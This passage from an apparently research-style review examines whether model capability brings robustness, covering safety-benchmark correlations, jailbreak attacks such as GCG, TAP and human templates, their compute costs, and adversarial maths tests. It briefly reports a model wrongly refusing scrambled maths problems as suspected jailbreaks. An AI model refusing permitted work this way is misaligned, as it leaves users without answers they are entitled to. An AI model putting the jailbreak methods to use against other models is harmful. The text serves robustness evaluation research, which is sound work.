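Comparing sizes within one model family reduces this problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5, and with Tulu 3 they held size constant and varied the training. A fuller study would combine the two comparisons by giving every size several amounts of adversarial training, including none. This would cover the case missing from the invented data, a highly capable model with no adversarial training. But size is only one source of capability, and a family of open models may not include any as capable as the best commercial ones.

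### Robustness tests that measure capability

A robustness test can also turn into a test of capability as its attacks age. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For language models, their method had three steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
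2. They found the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score. Among 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark results.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

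For image classifiers, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models were more robust.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people devised to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes, optimised against older models | 0.66 |
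| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes, optimised against early chat models | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates that people had used online | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote | −0.43 |
| GCG | Token strings found with the gradient | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| PGD | Small pixel changes that follow the gradient | −0.42 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the older text tests and ImageNet-A now mostly measure capability. On the ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, the correlation with capability was already 0.62, so the adversarial changes did little to make these tests measure anything else. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool particular models, and for later models they are just difficult questions.

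The negative correlations are only weak evidence against the idea that capability brings robustness. The three jailbreak tests used attacks developed on other models, and Ren and colleagues didn't control for safety training. With 26 models, only the TAP result would be statistically significant by the usual standard. The PGD result comes from 63 adversarially trained classifiers, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 8, twice the usual limit for ImageNet.

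Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If robustness rose with capability even against attacks newly developed for each model, that would be strong evidence that capability brings robustness. With old attacks, the correlation may show only that newer models do better on old questions.

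### Fresh attackers with equal budgets

Researchers therefore need to develop new attacks for every model they compare. Even then, an attack may fail because of bad luck in the search for it. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, the victims from rounds five, six and eight resisted the attackers trained to beat them relatively well. But the attacker from round nine beat all three, even when the victims searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim. To guard against this, researchers can train several attackers from different starting points and test each of them on every model.

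The attackers also need comparable budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that gives in on the tenth attempt. If the budget is ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Counting attempts isn't enough either, because one attempt can take far more computation than another. A language model needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens, where N is its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters and typical text lengths, leaving out the model that judges the answers:

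- A template attack needs one answer of about 250 tokens, which takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion operations.
- A GCG step tests 128 candidate strings of about 100 tokens, including the request, and calculates a gradient that costs as much as about three more. That takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 trillion operations, plus 3.5 trillion for the answer.

One GCG step takes more than 50 times as much computation as one template attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues account for this difference by plotting a risk-compute curve, which shows how the share of requests on which an attack succeeds rises with the average computation used. They repeated each attack with ten random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. The curve can show that one model is safer against an attacker with few resources and another against an attacker with many. But it doesn't include the human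 work of inventing a template, so expert hours are a useful second measure.

### Separating ability from refusal

A weak model can look robust because it cannot do what the attacker wants. Suppose a small model complies with 90% of harmful requests under attack, but can produce a usable answer to only 20% of those. The attack succeeds 18% of the time. A larger model complies with 40% and can answer 90% of those, so the attack succeeds 36% of the time. The larger model looks less robust, although it refuses far more often. This could explain part of the negative correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks that Ren and colleagues found.

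A low starting score can have a similar effect in tests of accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems in Bangla. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems, while Llama 3 8B's fell by only 3.2 percentage points on another. According to the paper, Llama's drop was probably small because its accuracy started at only 26.4% and had little room to fall.

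Refusals can also make a capable model look weak. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems in scrambled text. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as a jailbreak. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reporting how often a model refuses separately from how well it performs when it attempts the task. For harmful requests, they can estimate ability with harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

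### Saturated exams and human baselines

Capability scores become less useful when the best models approach 100%. On an exam of 200 questions, the score of a model that gets 98% right on average will typically vary by about one point through chance, so scores of 97% and 99% barely distinguish two models. Their robustness may still differ greatly, and the correlation between capability scores and robustness will then be low even if capability strongly affects robustness. Combining benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did, delays the problem, but two of their 12 benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, are among those that Golikov and colleagues describe as nearly saturated.

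Researchers also need to know how people perform on altered problems, because a change meant to be harmless may make a problem harder for anyone. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested both people and language models. In one original problem, workers made products together, so the total depended on the number of workers. In the altered version, people walked together, so the distance didn't depend on how many people there were. The altered problems were easier for people, but the models' accuracy fell significantly. In 52.8% of their wrong answers, the models used the original problem's method.

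### Tests in competition mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of study because the best models are very strong at it and most competition problems have a single correct answer. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that would make a model get a problem wrong. GPT-4o revised problems up to 20 times to fool DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the reasoning models that were the final targets. GPT-4o succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved.

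Of those 574 altered problems, 114 also seemed to lead the stronger DeepSeek R1 to a wrong answer. However, human reviewers found that only about 60% of the 114 kept the original meaning, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so only around half of the apparent successes were genuine.

Rajeev and colleagues then chose three sentences that could be added to any problem. One was advice about saving money, another was a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third was a question about whether the answer might be around 175. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error.

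Part of that threefold rise may come from how errors were counted. Even if the sentences had no effect, a model with a 1.5% error rate would make at least one error in three independent attempts about 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences are a better guide. The question about 175 doubled R1's errors, and the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7. The sentence about cats appears to have made no difference, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. None of the sentences caused errors on the problems from AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions.

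Newer models handle some much stranger changes well. Golikov and colleagues rewrote AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, mixing two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. They told the model how to undo most of the changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

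This fits the view that capability brings robustness, but the test has the same limit as tests with foggy photographs in image recognition. Every model faced the same 13 changes, and nobody searched for the ones that would hurt a particular model most. Even the fixed changes exposed an odd weakness in Gemini, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Some of the weaker models' losses may also come from the length limit, because an answer that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

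*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that uses 180 harder problems. Most are at olympiad level, and half had never appeared online. Mathematicians are writing each solution as a short program, so that the organisers can change the numbers and calculate the new answer automatically. The organisers report that such variants can systematically mislead leading models, including GPT-5.2.

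Contestants have to use a model's internal workings to predict whether it will still answer a problem correctly after these changes. If this is possible, researchers could estimate robustness without finding a successful attack. The organisers' early methods were right up to 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results are due in December 2026. However, the competition counts a model as fragile on a problem only if it fails on most of the variants, whereas an attacker needs only one failure.

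These tests don't yet do what Tseng and colleagues recommended. Rajeev and colleagues searched for failures in a weaker model and reused them, while Golikov and colleagues didn't search at all. *Seirênes* (2026) comes closer to an adaptive attacker because it uses adversarial self-play in which the distractions change over time. A direct test would give an attacker the same budget against each of several models and let it look for new distractions for each one. It could use the kinds of change listed in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), including new numbers, irrelevant facts and merged problems.

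### Programming and forecasting

None of these mathematics tests covers programming or forecasting, and Golikov and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to coding. Tests of prompt injection on coding agents don't measure programming skill. An adversarial test of that skill would let an attacker reword the task, or add harmless but distracting code, until the model wrote a faulty program. Hidden tests could check the program automatically, so an attacker could practise many times, as the Go adversaries did.

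Forecasting is harder to test because the right answer may not be known for months. Questions about past events avoid the wait, but the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Consistency checks, like those Fluri and colleagues used on chess engines, don't require a known outcome. A model's probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by the following December. An attacker could search for wordings or background articles that make the model break such rules. These checks miss errors that are consistent with one another, so researchers would also need to compare the model's forecasts with what happened.
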